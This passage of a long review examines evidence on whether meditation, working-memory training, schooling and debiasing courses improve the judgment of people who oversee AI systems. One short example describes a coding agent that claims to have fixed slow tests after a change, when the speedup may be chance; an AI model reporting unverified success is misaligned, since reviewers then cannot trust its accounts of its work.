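Two training studies have tested this directly, with conflicting results. In a 2014 randomised trial, Baird, Mrazek and colleagues found that two weeks of meditation training improved metacognitive accuracy on a memory test but not on a perception test. Schmidt, Reyes and colleagues reported in 2019 that training people to observe their bodies reduced their metacognitive accuracy, while training them to observe their thoughts made no difference. The first result is mildly encouraging for code reviewers, who rely more on memory and reasoning than on fine perception, but it needs repeating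 with material closer to what they review.

Research on experienced meditators has mostly tested how well they know their bodies. Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues (2012), in *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy*, studied 38 people with between 1 and 15,000 hours of practice. Each did a half-hour body scan and then rated how clear or intense the sensations had been in 20 parts of the body. The researchers correlated each person's ratings with published figures for how finely people can feel touch in each part and how much of the brain's touch area serves it. The average correlation was 0.44 among the nine most experienced meditators and −0.11 among the nine least experienced, whose ratings bore almost no relation to the published figures.

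The published figures, however, came from other people, not from the meditators. Fox and colleagues themselves say that people doing this practice tend to feel clear sensations in the fingers and face and dull ones in the back and legs. Someone who has heard this on several retreats could match the published averages by reporting what they had learned to expect. The experts were also 21 years older on average than the novices. With nine people in each group, only a *d* of about 1 or more would be statistically significant.

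Other studies of bodily self-knowledge have had mixed results. Fox and colleagues cite one in which long-term meditators' reports of their emotions matched their physical arousal better than other people's did, and another that found no difference. Zanesco and colleagues also call the results mixed, though they mention an experiment in which six days of body-scan practice led people to make fewer reports of touches that had not happened, an error at least related to the false alarm.

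*Reducing Choice-Blindness?* (Lachaud, Jacquet and Baratgin, 2022) reports a test that is closer to oversight. Online, 66 people chose the face they preferred in each of 15 pairs of similar faces. For three pairs, they explained their choice and then saw the rejected face presented as the one they had chosen. The 31 experienced meditators, who had practised several times a week for at least a year, noticed 63.4% of the swaps, compared with 38.0% for the 35 people who had never meditated. As in Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command, nobody had warned the participants.

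Lachaud and colleagues suggest that meditators have better access to their own reasoning, but a person could also catch the swap by remembering the face, without knowing why they had preferred it. The researchers did not assign people to meditate, so the two groups may already have differed. Scores on a mindfulness questionnaire did not predict who noticed the swap. Lachaud and colleagues take this to mean that practice matters and personality does not, but the questionnaire could equally have failed to measure whatever made the difference.

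In an earlier experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues, which did not rely on meditators, people normally noticed 33% of swapped photographs, but they noticed 80% when an interviewer first led them back through how they had made the choice. The interviews did not help people notice swaps on choices they had not been interviewed about. For a few important approvals, then, questioning a reviewer about how they reached their decision might help more than a year of meditation practice, though it would be impractical for every shell command.

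### False memories

Suspending judgment may make people more likely to mistake their thoughts for memories of real events. People often have to work out whether they saw something or only thought of it, and one clue is that thinking leaves traces of mental effort in memory. Wilson and colleagues reasoned that if meditators simply watch their thoughts without working on them, they will leave fewer such traces and make this mistake more often. A reviewer might then remember seeing a safety check that they had only assumed was there.

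In one experiment, 153 students listened to a meditation or mind-wandering recording and then saw 15 words such as "garbage", "waste" and "landfill". Afterwards, 39% of the meditators wrongly recalled seeing "trash", compared with 20% of those who heard the mind-wandering recording. A second experiment, with 140 students and six lists, found false recall rates of 34% and 26%. The two groups correctly recalled about the same number of words.

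The third experiment measured *d*′, or sensitivity, which is how well a person separates two kinds of item regardless of how ready they are to say yes. The formula is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Here a hit meant recognising a word from the list, and a false alarm meant "recognising" a related word that was not on it. After meditation, the average *d*′ of 215 students fell from 1.60 to 1.42. Hits hardly changed, but false alarms rose from 20% to 25%. However, all 215 meditated. By the second test they had already studied one list of a hundred words and taken a test on it, and tiredness or confusion between the lists could have produced the same fall.

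Sherman and Grange, in *Exploring the impact of mindfulness on false-memory susceptibility*, also found that the word lists used before the recordings in the second experiment were more likely to provoke false memories than those used afterwards. False recall should therefore have dropped if the recordings had no effect. In the mind-wandering group it stayed level, so that group may also have become more prone to false memories.

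Sherman and Grange then ran a preregistered experiment with 287 people and added a third group, who spent the 15 minutes joining dots. The three groups did not differ in true or false memories, though some unplanned analyses hinted at more false memories after meditation. The meditation and mind-wandering recordings also raised overall self-reported mindfulness by similar amounts. That is a problem for Hafenbrack's experiments too, since they also compared meditation with mind-wandering.

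Later studies have found mixed effects of mindfulness meditation on false memories. Bitton, Chatburn and Immink (2023), in *The Influence of Focused Attention and Open Monitoring Mindfulness Meditation States*, list findings of increases, decreases and no change. In their own study, 34 beginners had more false memories after either style of meditation, but there was no comparison group that didn't meditate. *Mindfulness and false memories* used realistic scenes in virtual reality instead of word lists and found no increase. Metres and Nyhus (2025), in *Impacts of Mindfulness Meditation on Episodic Memory*, reviewed 26 papers and concluded that mindfulness moderately improves accurate memory but may either increase or reduce false memories.

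A short meditation probably has little effect on false memory either way. The finding that it increases false memories deserves the same caution as the finding that it reduces sunk-cost bias. Both came from comparing a 15-minute recorded meditation with mind-wandering, and other researchers who used a different comparison found neither effect.

### Feeling better than average

In 2018 Gebauer and colleagues reported that people rated themselves more favourably against others just after practising yoga or meditation than they did at other times. This is the opposite of what teachers often say, that meditation quiets the ego, which would make it easier to admit a mistake. The study followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four. One item asked meditators to compare their own freedom from bias with that of the average participant.

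The researchers think this happens because people come to value whatever they practise and then think themselves good at it. This would be a problem for overseers, because a course meant to reduce bias could leave them more confident that they had none. But the higher self-ratings may not be mistaken, since the study did not check them against how biased people really were. Some of the change may also just reflect a good mood after practice. In both of Williams and Polito's experiments, by contrast, people with higher mindfulness scores gave fewer answers designed to make themselves look good, with correlations of about −0.3.

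### Would advanced meditators do better?

Defenders of meditation can reply that none of this evidence tests what the teachers claim, because contemplative traditions describe insight as the result of years of practice. That objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to the favourable and unfavourable results from brief recordings.

It also predicts that judgment will improve with meditation experience, and that advanced meditators will do better even on days when they have not meditated. The advantage should be greatest when feelings cause the error, as when someone cannot bear to write off a loss, and smaller when people don't know how to combine two probabilities.

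Existing studies of advanced meditators barely test these predictions. They have measured touch, emotional arousal, responses to the swapped faces, vigilance on long retreats and, to some extent, memory. Metres and Nyhus describe one memory study that carefully matched meditators with other people on age, education, mental health and other factors. The meditators were better at recalling material unaided after a long delay, but not at recalling it with cues or at holding information in mind. Metres and Nyhus warn that comparisons of beginners and experts generally fail to account for differences that existed before anyone meditated.

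The one result on dose is not what the reply needs. Fox and colleagues found that accuracy about touch rose with the logarithm of practice time:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × ln(hours).

On this curve, each doubling of practice time adds the same amount, so going from 50 hours to 100 helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. If judgment followed the same pattern, much of the benefit would come early, and trials of beginners should detect some of it. But data from 38 people could not rule out the possibility that insight arrives suddenly after long practice.

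The reply that the meditators were not advanced enough becomes empty if it can be used to dismiss every disappointing result. In a fair test, researchers would therefore decide who counts as advanced before testing anyone, based on hours of practice or the judgment of teachers. They would compare these people with others of similar age and education who had spent as many years on another demanding discipline, such as classical music, and would not tell either group that the study was about meditation. The tasks would need right answers. For example, participants could answer hard questions and rate their confidence in each answer, or look for faults planted in a plausible report. With about 64 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5).

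Even then, self-selection could explain a difference. To rule it out, researchers would have to test people before they started meditating and follow them for years, preferably assigning places on long retreats at random.

Even a positive result would be evidence only about the top ceiling, because the nine experts in Fox and colleagues' study had practised for an average of 7,231 hours, the equivalent of more than three years of full-time work.

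## Does brain training make people better thinkers in general?

Brain training means repeated practice on short mental exercises, usually on a computer, in the hope of improving thinking well beyond those exercises. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, call it a multi-billion-dollar industry and note that the American military uses its techniques. If it worked, it would be especially useful for people who oversee AI. An employer cannot train reviewers to spot every fault an AI system might produce, but reviewers who reasoned better in general would judge all of its work better.

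### Why exercising memory might improve reasoning

The best-studied programmes exercise working memory, the system that holds a little information in mind while a person works on it. A code reviewer uses it to remember what a variable contains while reading the line that changes it. People with more working memory tend to have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. *Training Working Memory for Two Years* (Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm, 2022) puts the correlation at about 0.85 after allowing for measurement error.

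According to one theory, working memory limits how well people can think. Someone who can hold only four facts in mind at once can't solve a puzzle that requires five. If practice raised their limit to five, they should get better at puzzles, mathematics and any other work that the lower limit had held back.

The rival theory dates from 1901, when Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have elements in common. Analytic geometry helps a student with calculus because the subjects overlap, while Latin grammar does not. On this view the correlation of 0.85 is beside the point. It shows that people with good working memories reason well, but not that practising a memory test enlarges anyone's memory. (Debiasing lessons face the same problem of transfer, though they teach rules instead of exercising a capacity.)

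The *n*-back, one of the most popular exercises, shows why it is hard to tell the two theories apart by looking only at the training. In Watrin and colleagues' version, a person watches a grid of 16 cells. A marker appears in one cell for half a second, then moves to another, with a new position every 1.5 to 2 seconds. In the 2-back, the person must say each time whether the marker is where it was two steps earlier. If the positions are B, D, B, A, D, A, the third matches the first and the sixth matches the fourth. The person has to remember the last two positions, compare each new one with the older of the two, and then drop the older one. The 3-back and 4-back require remembering the last three and four positions.

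Someone who improves from the 2-back to the 4-back may have a larger working memory, or they may have learned to name the cells and rehearse them in groups, which would be useless for anything except an *n*-back. Only a test on a different task can show which has happened.

### Gains shrink with distance

*Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled 43 studies of 2,140 people, with an average age of at least 60 in each study. It sorted the tests by their similarity to the training. Gains on other memory tests counted as near transfer, and gains on all other tests, such as reasoning, language and mental speed, counted as far transfer.

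| What the test measured | Effect size (*g*) |
|---|---|
| The trained tasks | 0.88 |
| Near transfer, all memory tests | 0.27 |
| – variants of the trained task | 0.35 |
| – other tests of short-term or working memory | 0.23 |
| – remembering lists and events | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, all studies | 0.12 |
| – against inactive controls | 0.26 |
| – against active controls | −0.01 |

The effect of brain training shrinks steadily as the tests become less like the exercises, as the common-elements theory predicts. On the least similar tests, trained people reasoned better than people who had done little or nothing, but no better than people who had spent the time on another demanding task, such as searching for shapes on a screen. Gains on tests similar to the exercises are also uncertain. Guye and von Bastian (2017) gave 142 older adults 25 sessions of either working-memory training or visual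 search, and found that the memory training gave no advantage even on untrained memory tests.

The same pattern holds at other ages and for other kinds of training. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of other meta-analyses and tests whether they differ by more than chance. It covered 14 meta-analyses and 21,968 people who had trained their working memory, played video games, learned music or chess, or played games that combine mental and physical exercise. Working-memory training produced near transfer in healthy adults, with an effect of 0.20, or 0.14 after the researchers kept only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias. Average far-transfer effects for different programmes and populations ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 before these adjustments and from −0.03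 to 0.02 after them, and chance could account for all the remaining differences.

The correction for publication bias deserves a closer look, because "no far transfer at all" partly rests on it. The main method fits a line through the studies,

*g* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × SE,

where SE is a study's standard error, which is larger in small studies. If small studies report bigger effects, the line slopes upwards, and *b*₀ estimates what a study with no sampling error would find. Such estimates can be unreliable when a meta-analysis has few studies. And when this test gave no sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally used whichever of their corrected estimates was closest to zero, a rule that favours the conclusion they reached. Gobet and Sala also wrote many of the meta-analyses that they cite.

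Watrin and colleagues list three meta-analyses of working-memory training by other teams, which estimated far transfer against active controls at 0.05, 0.11 and 0.14. None differed significantly from zero. It seems safest to conclude that far transfer is between zero and about 0.1, which would mean finding less than one extra fault on the imaginary test with 40 planted faults.

### Forty hours over two years

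Most of these studies were short. Watrin and colleagues cite a review in which the median course lasted eight hours, and they argue that nobody should expect eight hours to change a system that people use all day. So they ran a study that lasted two school years. Every two weeks, 112 German teenagers spent an hour on the *n*-back and two other memory tasks. Another 113 took only the tests at the start and end.

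The trained students got much better at the exercises. Their *n*-back scores rose from 50% to 77%, while the untrained students' rose from 56% to 62%. On a combined measure of the three tasks, the benefit of training was 2.37 standard deviations. But the trained students' fluid intelligence scores rose by only 7.3 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the untrained students. Both groups would be expected to improve as they grew older and attended school, and the difference between them (*d* = 0.08) could easily be due to chance. On a test of general knowledge, the trained group did slightly worse, by a *d* of 0.10.

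The researchers did not assign students at random, and the final analysis included only 57% of those who signed up for the training, compared with 82% of the control group. With groups this size, they could also have missed a true gain of 0.2. Still, a comparison with untrained students should favor the training, and there was no visible benefit. Because the control group had no tasks, this result also answers a possible objection to the meta-analyses, that the tasks given to active control groups improve reasoning too and so hide the benefit of training.

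### What defenders say

Forty hours may still be too few, but the evidence that longer training works better is mixed. *Does Dosage Drive Durability?* (2026) compared 10 and 20 hours of computerised training in older people with mild neurocognitive disorder. Both groups did better on cognitive tests after training, but only the 20-hour group still had significant gains in daily functioning six months later. This is some evidence for more training, though the patients rated their own functioning. Among the healthy older adults in Sala and colleagues' analysis, longer courses did not produce significantly larger gains on either the trained tasks or other memory tests.

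Another reply is that averages conceal real differences. In 2019 a group of 48 researchers led by Green argued that each kind of training produces its own pattern of effects. If so, pooling chess with the *n*-back makes little sense. Gobet and Sala answer with a textbook example of how chance can produce apparent differences. A computer generated the results of 30 studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer from one true correlation of 0.33, and assigned the organisations' features at random. The correlations still ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 83% of the studies in large organisations were statistically significant, compared with half of those in small ones. Studies of brain training have a median of about 20 people per group, so their results will vary in much the same way even if every programme has the same effect.

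This evidence is better at showing whether programmes work on average than whether they help particular people, because studies can all have the same average effect while individuals within them respond differently. Some researchers have reported more transfer among people who are highly motivated or who enjoy thinking. However, if the average is zero and some people gain, others must lose, and nobody has offered a convincing reason why memory exercises would make anyone reason worse. To make use of such differences, an employer would also need to know in advance who would benefit.

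Defenders and critics of brain training both complain about which outcomes studies measure. Watrin and colleagues distrust studies that measure intelligence with a single kind of puzzle, since people may learn a trick that works on both the puzzle and the training, so they used verbal, numerical and visual problems. A 2024 randomised trial described in NIHR's *Brain training improved thinking memory and attention in older people* reported gains on several abilities, but these count as transfer only to the extent that the tests differed from the exercises. Many defenders would rather measure whether people drive safely and stay independent than use laboratory tests. Their evidence on those outcomes comes mainly from one very large trial.

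### The ACTIVE trial

Between 1998 and 1999, the Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly (ACTIVE) study recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over and randomly assigned them to one of three courses or to no training. Each course had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. One taught memory techniques, and another taught ways to find the pattern in a series. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes the third, speed training, as a computer task in which people identified an object that flashed in the centre of the screen while spotting a second one towards the edge. The flashes became shorter as people improved. The study randomly chose about half of those who finished at least eight sessions for booster sessions roughly one and three years later.

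Training improved the skills that people had practised, and for speed and reasoning the advantage remained after ten years. Its effects on everyday life are less clear. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* (2025), a report on a newer trial, presents ACTIVE as strong evidence that speed training generalises, and cites a 48% reduction in at-fault car crashes among trained drivers. But the same drivers had more crashes that were not their fault, and no fewer overall, according to *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults*. Driving also has much in common with an exercise in noticing things at the edge of one's vision, so safer driving would not refute the common-elements theory.

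The trial made headlines again in February 2026. Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, matched 2,021 participants to their medical insurance claims up to 2019. Among people who received speed training and were assigned to boosters, the hazard ratio for a dementia diagnosis was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.95), meaning that at any given time their rate of new diagnoses was about 25% below the control group's. The ratio was 1.01 for speed training without boosters.

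None of the three courses as a whole made a significant difference. The ratios were 0.87 for speed, 0.85 for memory and 0.88 for reasoning, so speed training stands out only when the groups are split by who had boosters. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the medical statistician Baptiste Leurent calls these three the only valid randomised comparisons with the control group. To qualify for boosters, people had to finish most of the course, which the frailest may not have managed, while the control group included everyone. Of those who did not qualify, 52% later received a dementia diagnosis, compared with 43% of those who did, which supports this concern.

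Leurent also objects that Coe and colleagues made six such comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests. If training did nothing and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The researchers' preregistration also did not mention boosters, which they describe as an oversight. Their best evidence compares people within the speed group who were randomly given boosters with those who were not, which avoids the problem of who qualified. The ratio for that comparison was 0.81, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00. This result is suggestive and worth following up, but borderline.

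Even if the effect is real, it is almost no evidence about judgment. A later dementia diagnosis means that an old person kept the abilities they already had for longer, or saw a doctor later, not that they reasoned better at 70 than at 69. It is even weaker evidence that a healthy 35-year-old auditor would find more faults after the same course. Gross, Rebok and Boot, two of them ACTIVE researchers, write in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (2019) that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or to everyday functioning.

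### Schooling

Schooling, which nearly everyone has already had, is the one kind of mental training that does seem to raise intelligence test scores broadly. This is hard to prove because clever children stay in school longer. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled three kinds of study that try to separate the effect of schooling from the effect of who stays in school. Some compare people who had the same test scores earlier in life but then got different amounts of education. Others use changes in the law that made whole cohorts stay in school longer. The third kind uses cut-off dates for starting school, which give children born a few days apart different amounts of schooling at almost the same age.

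Across 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimate that each extra year of education adds between about one and five IQ points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so this is a *d* of roughly 0.07 to 0.33 per year. A year of school involves far more training than a typical brain-training programme. If it contains about 1,000 hours of lessons, 40 hours at the same rate would add between 0.04 and 0.2 of an IQ point, far too little for any trial to detect. Short trials therefore cannot rule out that brain training is as effective, hour for hour, as schooling, but a gain that small would be worthless to an employer.

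School could raise IQ scores without raising general ability, because an IQ test combines many kinds of question and school might teach only some of them. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, examined this in 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied tests at 70. If education raised general ability, it should have improved each test score in proportion to how strongly that test depends on general ability. The data fitted better with education improving particular skills directly. This was an observational study of one group, so it cannot settle the question for every kind of schooling. But it agrees with the results of brain training, where people became much better at what they practised and hardly better at anything else.

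The dispute matters less to employers than to psychologists. Two of Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's three kinds of study concern children and teenagers. A company can't give its reviewers several more years of school to gain a few IQ points, but it can choose what to teach them. If education mainly builds particular skills, 40 hours spent on the security faults in AI-written code should help a code reviewer more than 40 hours of the *n*-back.

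## Can people be taught to avoid cognitive biases?

If mental training mostly builds the skills that people practise, an employer could try teaching people to avoid particular errors. A cognitive bias, such as anchoring or the sunk-cost bias, is an error that people tend to make in a predictable direction. Debiasing is any training or procedure meant to reduce such errors. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) divide the methods into those that change the person, such as courses, games and videos, and those that change the task, such as redrawing a confusing graph.

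### Why knowing about a bias is not enough

Suppose a coding agent's tests run unusually slowly. The agent changes a setting, the next run is faster, and the agent reports that it has fixed the problem. The reviewer may know about regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But nothing in the agent's report would remind them of it, so this knowledge helps only if they recognise for themselves that the next run would probably have been faster anyway.

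*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites several studies in which people did not apply their training to unfamiliar problems because they did not recognise the underlying structure. Experts have the same difficulty. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like untrained patients, change their preference between two treatments when they see death rates instead of the equivalent survival rates.

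Looking inward does not help much either. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) explains that people notice the result of an intuitive judgment, such as a feeling that nuclear power is unsafe, but not the process that produced it. They therefore find no bias when they look for it, and tend to think they are less biased than other people, an error called the bias blind spot. Among the analysts and students in this study, the size of a person's blind spot was unrelated to how many biased answers they gave, with correlations below 0.1. Employers therefore can't identify who needs debiasing training by asking people how biased they think they are.

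### The main methods

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four kinds of debiasing training: warning people that a bias exists, explaining which way it pushes their judgment, giving them feedback on their own answers, and coaching them through extended practice. Many later courses combine these. Warnings are the simplest to give, but *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) cites several studies in which abstract knowledge of biases was not enough to reduce them.

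In another method, "consider the opposite", people think of reasons why their first judgment could be wrong. For example, a reviewer who believes that an agent has finished its task would look for signs that it has not. This avoids part of the recognition problem, because the reviewer can ask the same question about every judgment without knowing which bias is affecting it. However, people have to remember to ask the question and keep taking it seriously after many repetitions.

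Other courses teach explicit rules, such as ignoring sunk costs, and have students practice them. Educational games lead players into biased decisions and then show them what they did wrong.

### What the average course achieves

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) is the best summary of this research. The team found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, and could pool 41 of the trials. Students who took debiasing training showed less bias than control groups (*g* = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If the whole gain carried over to the imaginary test with 40 planted faults, a reviewer would find about two more.

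Even this modest figure may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated all the trials as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran or reported them could have distorted the results. They also found some risk of publication bias. The trials mostly tested the errors the training had targeted, so they provide little evidence about decisions outside the classroom.

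*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post by members of the review team, reports that confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, proved "almost impossible to budge". Overconfidence was easier to change. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Swaryandini suggests this is because people rarely hear that they were wrong and mostly remember being right, so feedback gives them new information.

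The team also says that games and practice with feedback work better than lectures. That is plausible, but the published abstract is worded more cautiously and leaves open which teaching methods work best.

### Games and videos

Some studies report effects several times larger than this average. Morewedge and colleagues tested two computer games and two videos for a research agency that serves the American intelligence agencies. In the first game, which takes about an hour, the player searches for a missing neighbour and has to judge people and test theories. After each of three levels, the player learns how biased their decisions were, is taught how to avoid the errors and does practice problems. The half-hour video explains the same biases and remedies but gives no practice or feedback.

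The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the tendency to explain what people do by their character instead of their circumstances. Biased answers fell by a *d* of 1.68 immediately after the game and 0.69 immediately after the video. Eight weeks later, the effects were 1.11 and 0.66. A second game and video covered three other biases, including anchoring. Their immediate effects were almost identical, at 1.74 for the game and 1.75 for the video. After twelve weeks, they were 1.16 and 1.07.

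The first experiment also shows that knowing about biases is different from avoiding them. People who had just watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising biases and telling them apart, while those who had played the game scored 59 but committed fewer biases.

These values of *d* compare people with themselves before the training. Everyone received either a game or a video, so no untrained group shows how much people would have improved just by taking the tests again. Korteling and colleagues describe a later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched an unrelated video. They were also less biased eight weeks later, though the games had a larger effect. So practice at the tests probably explains some, but not all, of Morewedge's result. Korteling and colleagues regard the anchoring result as meaningless, because answers to the questions meant to measure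 anchoring correlated so weakly with one another.

The first game taught only three of the six forms of confirmation bias on the test, yet after eight weeks players had improved more on the other three (*d* = 0.65) than on the forms they had practised (*d* = 0.24). Morewedge and colleagues take the improvement on the untaught forms as evidence that the training generalised. This evidence would be more convincing with an untrained comparison group, since repeated testing could improve answers on every form.

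### A decision nobody announced as a test

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether people who had played the first game would avoid confirmation bias when nothing reminded them of the game. Graduate business students in Paris signed up for sessions of the game over a period of 20 days. Separately, each student solved a business case in an ordinary class taught by different staff. Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had played the game before solving the case and 108 had not.

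The case put each student in charge of a racing team and asked them to decide whether to race in cold weather. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Comparing the two showed that an engine was almost certain to fail in the cold, so the right decision was to withdraw. Students who looked only at the failures would see no clear pattern. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launching in cold weather in 1986.

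Among trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the others. Sellier and colleagues originally described this as a 29% reduction, but the journal's current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19%, which matches the percentages: (72.2 − 58.8)/72.2 = 0.19. Korteling and colleagues misread the reduction as the share of students in whom the training transferred. The absolute difference is 13 percentage points, or roughly one student in seven, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.33.

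The researchers did not assign students to sessions at random, and students who sign up early may differ from those who sign up late. The trained group scored higher on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, but the effect remained after adjusting for those scores and for grades. It also appeared among the 50 students who played within a day of doing the case and so were probably more alike. In that group, half of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not. These results make self-selection a less likely explanation, but the study was not preregistered and needs repeating.

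Even if the game caused the whole difference, most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. Changing the task might have helped more. If the case had shown every race on a single graph, students would not have needed to remember to look for the missing evidence.

### Training professionals

Heerma van Voss and colleagues used the same racing case to teach rather than test. At a conference for people who had worked on a European country's national risk assessment, they gave a 15-minute lecture on biases and then led the group through the case. They did the same with master's students. Participants answered questions about testing hypotheses before and after the session, and 56 analysts and 116 students completed both questionnaires.

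The analysts were less biased than the students to begin with, even on questions unrelated to their work, but both groups showed less confirmation bias after the lesson and improved by about the same amount. This is encouraging for training professionals, since it suggests that experienced people can still be taught. But the study had no untrained group, and participants took the second test straight after the lesson, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training or whether it lasted a week. On average, analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions after training, and students to more than two fifths.

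### How few studies look further

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training (retention), or tested whether training changed people's behaviour in a different, realistic setting without telling them that it was a test (transfer). They found 52 articles after removing duplicates, of which 12 qualified. All 12 measured retention, mostly over 4 to 12 weeks. Only the racing study met their standard for transfer.

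Eleven of the 12 articles tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases that matter to intelligence agencies. The other, by Aczel and colleagues, compared teaching people about biases with teaching them to spot analogies between situations in which the same bias occurs. Four weeks later, only people who had practised spotting analogies still showed an improvement, and only on a combined score for four statistical errors. The result is slight, but it fits the idea that the main difficulty is recognising when a rule applies.

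Korteling and colleagues argue that biases arise from the way the brain works and that training may teach only a "trick" for certain kinds of problem. The racing study, for instance, measured only one part of confirmation bias, whether students looked for evidence against a hypothesis. A student can learn to check the second graph and still be no more willing to give up a cherished belief. Such narrow measures may be why the game studies report success with a bias that Swaryandini's team found so hard to reduce.

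For an employer, though, a trick may be enough. A reviewer who habitually asks what they would expect to see if an agent's report were false will catch more errors, even if their underlying tendencies haven't changed. But a narrow trick helps only with the kinds of error it fits, so reviewers would need several and would have to recognise when to use each one.

### A semester of recognising problems

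The undergraduate critical thinking course by Bishop and colleagues addressed the recognition problem most directly. It taught five rules: don't infer a cause from a correlation alone, allow for regression to the mean, ignore sunk costs, consider what else you could do with the same resources (opportunity costs), and don't expect independent events to even out (the gambler's fallacy).

The teaching had two steps. In the commitment step, the teacher gave students a case so easy that most applied the rule without help. In the case used for opportunity costs, a person who may choose one of three envelopes opens the first, finds five dollars and takes it without looking in the others. Students described the rule themselves and publicly agreed to it, and the teacher gave them a short rhyme or slogan to help them remember it.

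The recognition step lasted for the rest of the semester. Students worked through many harder cases, with problems for different rules mixed together so that they could not tell in advance which rule they needed. Someone who accepts that correlation does not prove causation may forget it when the subject is capital punishment or their own exercise routine. When students missed a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case and let them find the inconsistency themselves.

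Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in this class with 284 in other introductory philosophy courses. At the start and end of the semester, students read short arguments and rated how strongly the stated facts supported each conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). Five arguments each broke one of the rules, so low ratings were correct. Two were sound and deserved a rating of at least 4. Sixteen months later, 94 of the students rated a new set of arguments.

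| Argument | End of course: trained / untrained | *d* | 16 months later: trained / untrained | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers a cause from a correlation | 2.73 / 4.65 | 0.91 | 3.39 / 4.98 | 0.83 |
| Ignores regression to the mean | 2.04 / 4.96 | 1.42 | 3.18 / 4.25 | 0.96 |
| Honours a sunk cost | 1.41 / 5.55 | 2.01 | 1.86 / 4.17 | 1.00 |
| Ignores opportunity costs | 2.24 / 5.65 | 1.35 | 2.32 / 4.95 | 1.06 |
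| Commits the gambler's fallacy | 2.15 / 2.66 | 0.18 | 1.86 / 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Sound, about a cause | 3.97 / 4.24 | 0.15 | 3.68 / 4.17 | 0.18 |
| Sound, about what to do | 5.88 / 6.12 | 0.08 | 5.57 / 6.27 | 0.41 |

The course had large effects on four of the five errors. Few students in either group committed the fifth, the gambler's fallacy, even at the start, which left little room to improve. The values of *d* in the last column combine all three tests, including the one at the end of the course. The ratings given 16 months later, taken alone, show effects of about 0.6 for regression to the mean, 1.0 for causation, 1.3 for sunk costs and 1.5 for opportunity costs. By either measure, the gains were much larger than those of an average debiasing course, and they lasted far longer than most studies have checked.

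Students chose their own courses, so this was not a randomised trial. The two groups gave similar ratings at the start, so the critical thinking class probably did not attract better reasoners. But it may have attracted students who were keener to learn such rules, and an employer's staff might be less keen.

Only 28 trained students and 66 others took the final test, and those who returned could have been the ones who remembered the class best. That probably didn't create the effect, because about a quarter of each group came back, and the trained students who returned had done about as well at the end of the course as their class as a whole. With so few trained students, though, the size of the effect is uncertain.

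The tests are a bigger concern. Each rule had only one question at each sitting, so the result for sunk costs, for example, depends heavily on one story. The researchers, one of whom had taught the class, sent out the final test, which used new stories in the same format. Former students could easily have guessed what kind of thinking was expected. The racing study had no such cue, and its effect was much smaller. Nobody has tested whether Bishop's students also avoid these errors in their own decisions, when nothing reminds them of the class.

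Cost is another limitation. The researchers call the course expensive and think its long practice and feedback were probably important to its success, so a company could not expect the same results from an afternoon's workshop. But one semester is a realistic amount of training for a professional auditor, and these rules apply to much of what an auditor reads.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

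A course could reduce biased answers just by making people suspicious. In the racing study, withdrawing was always right, so a student who had only become more cautious would have seemed less biased. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the result, but a student could come to prefer the safe option without becoming less confident in their decision. To rule out caution, they would have needed a second case in which racing was the right choice.

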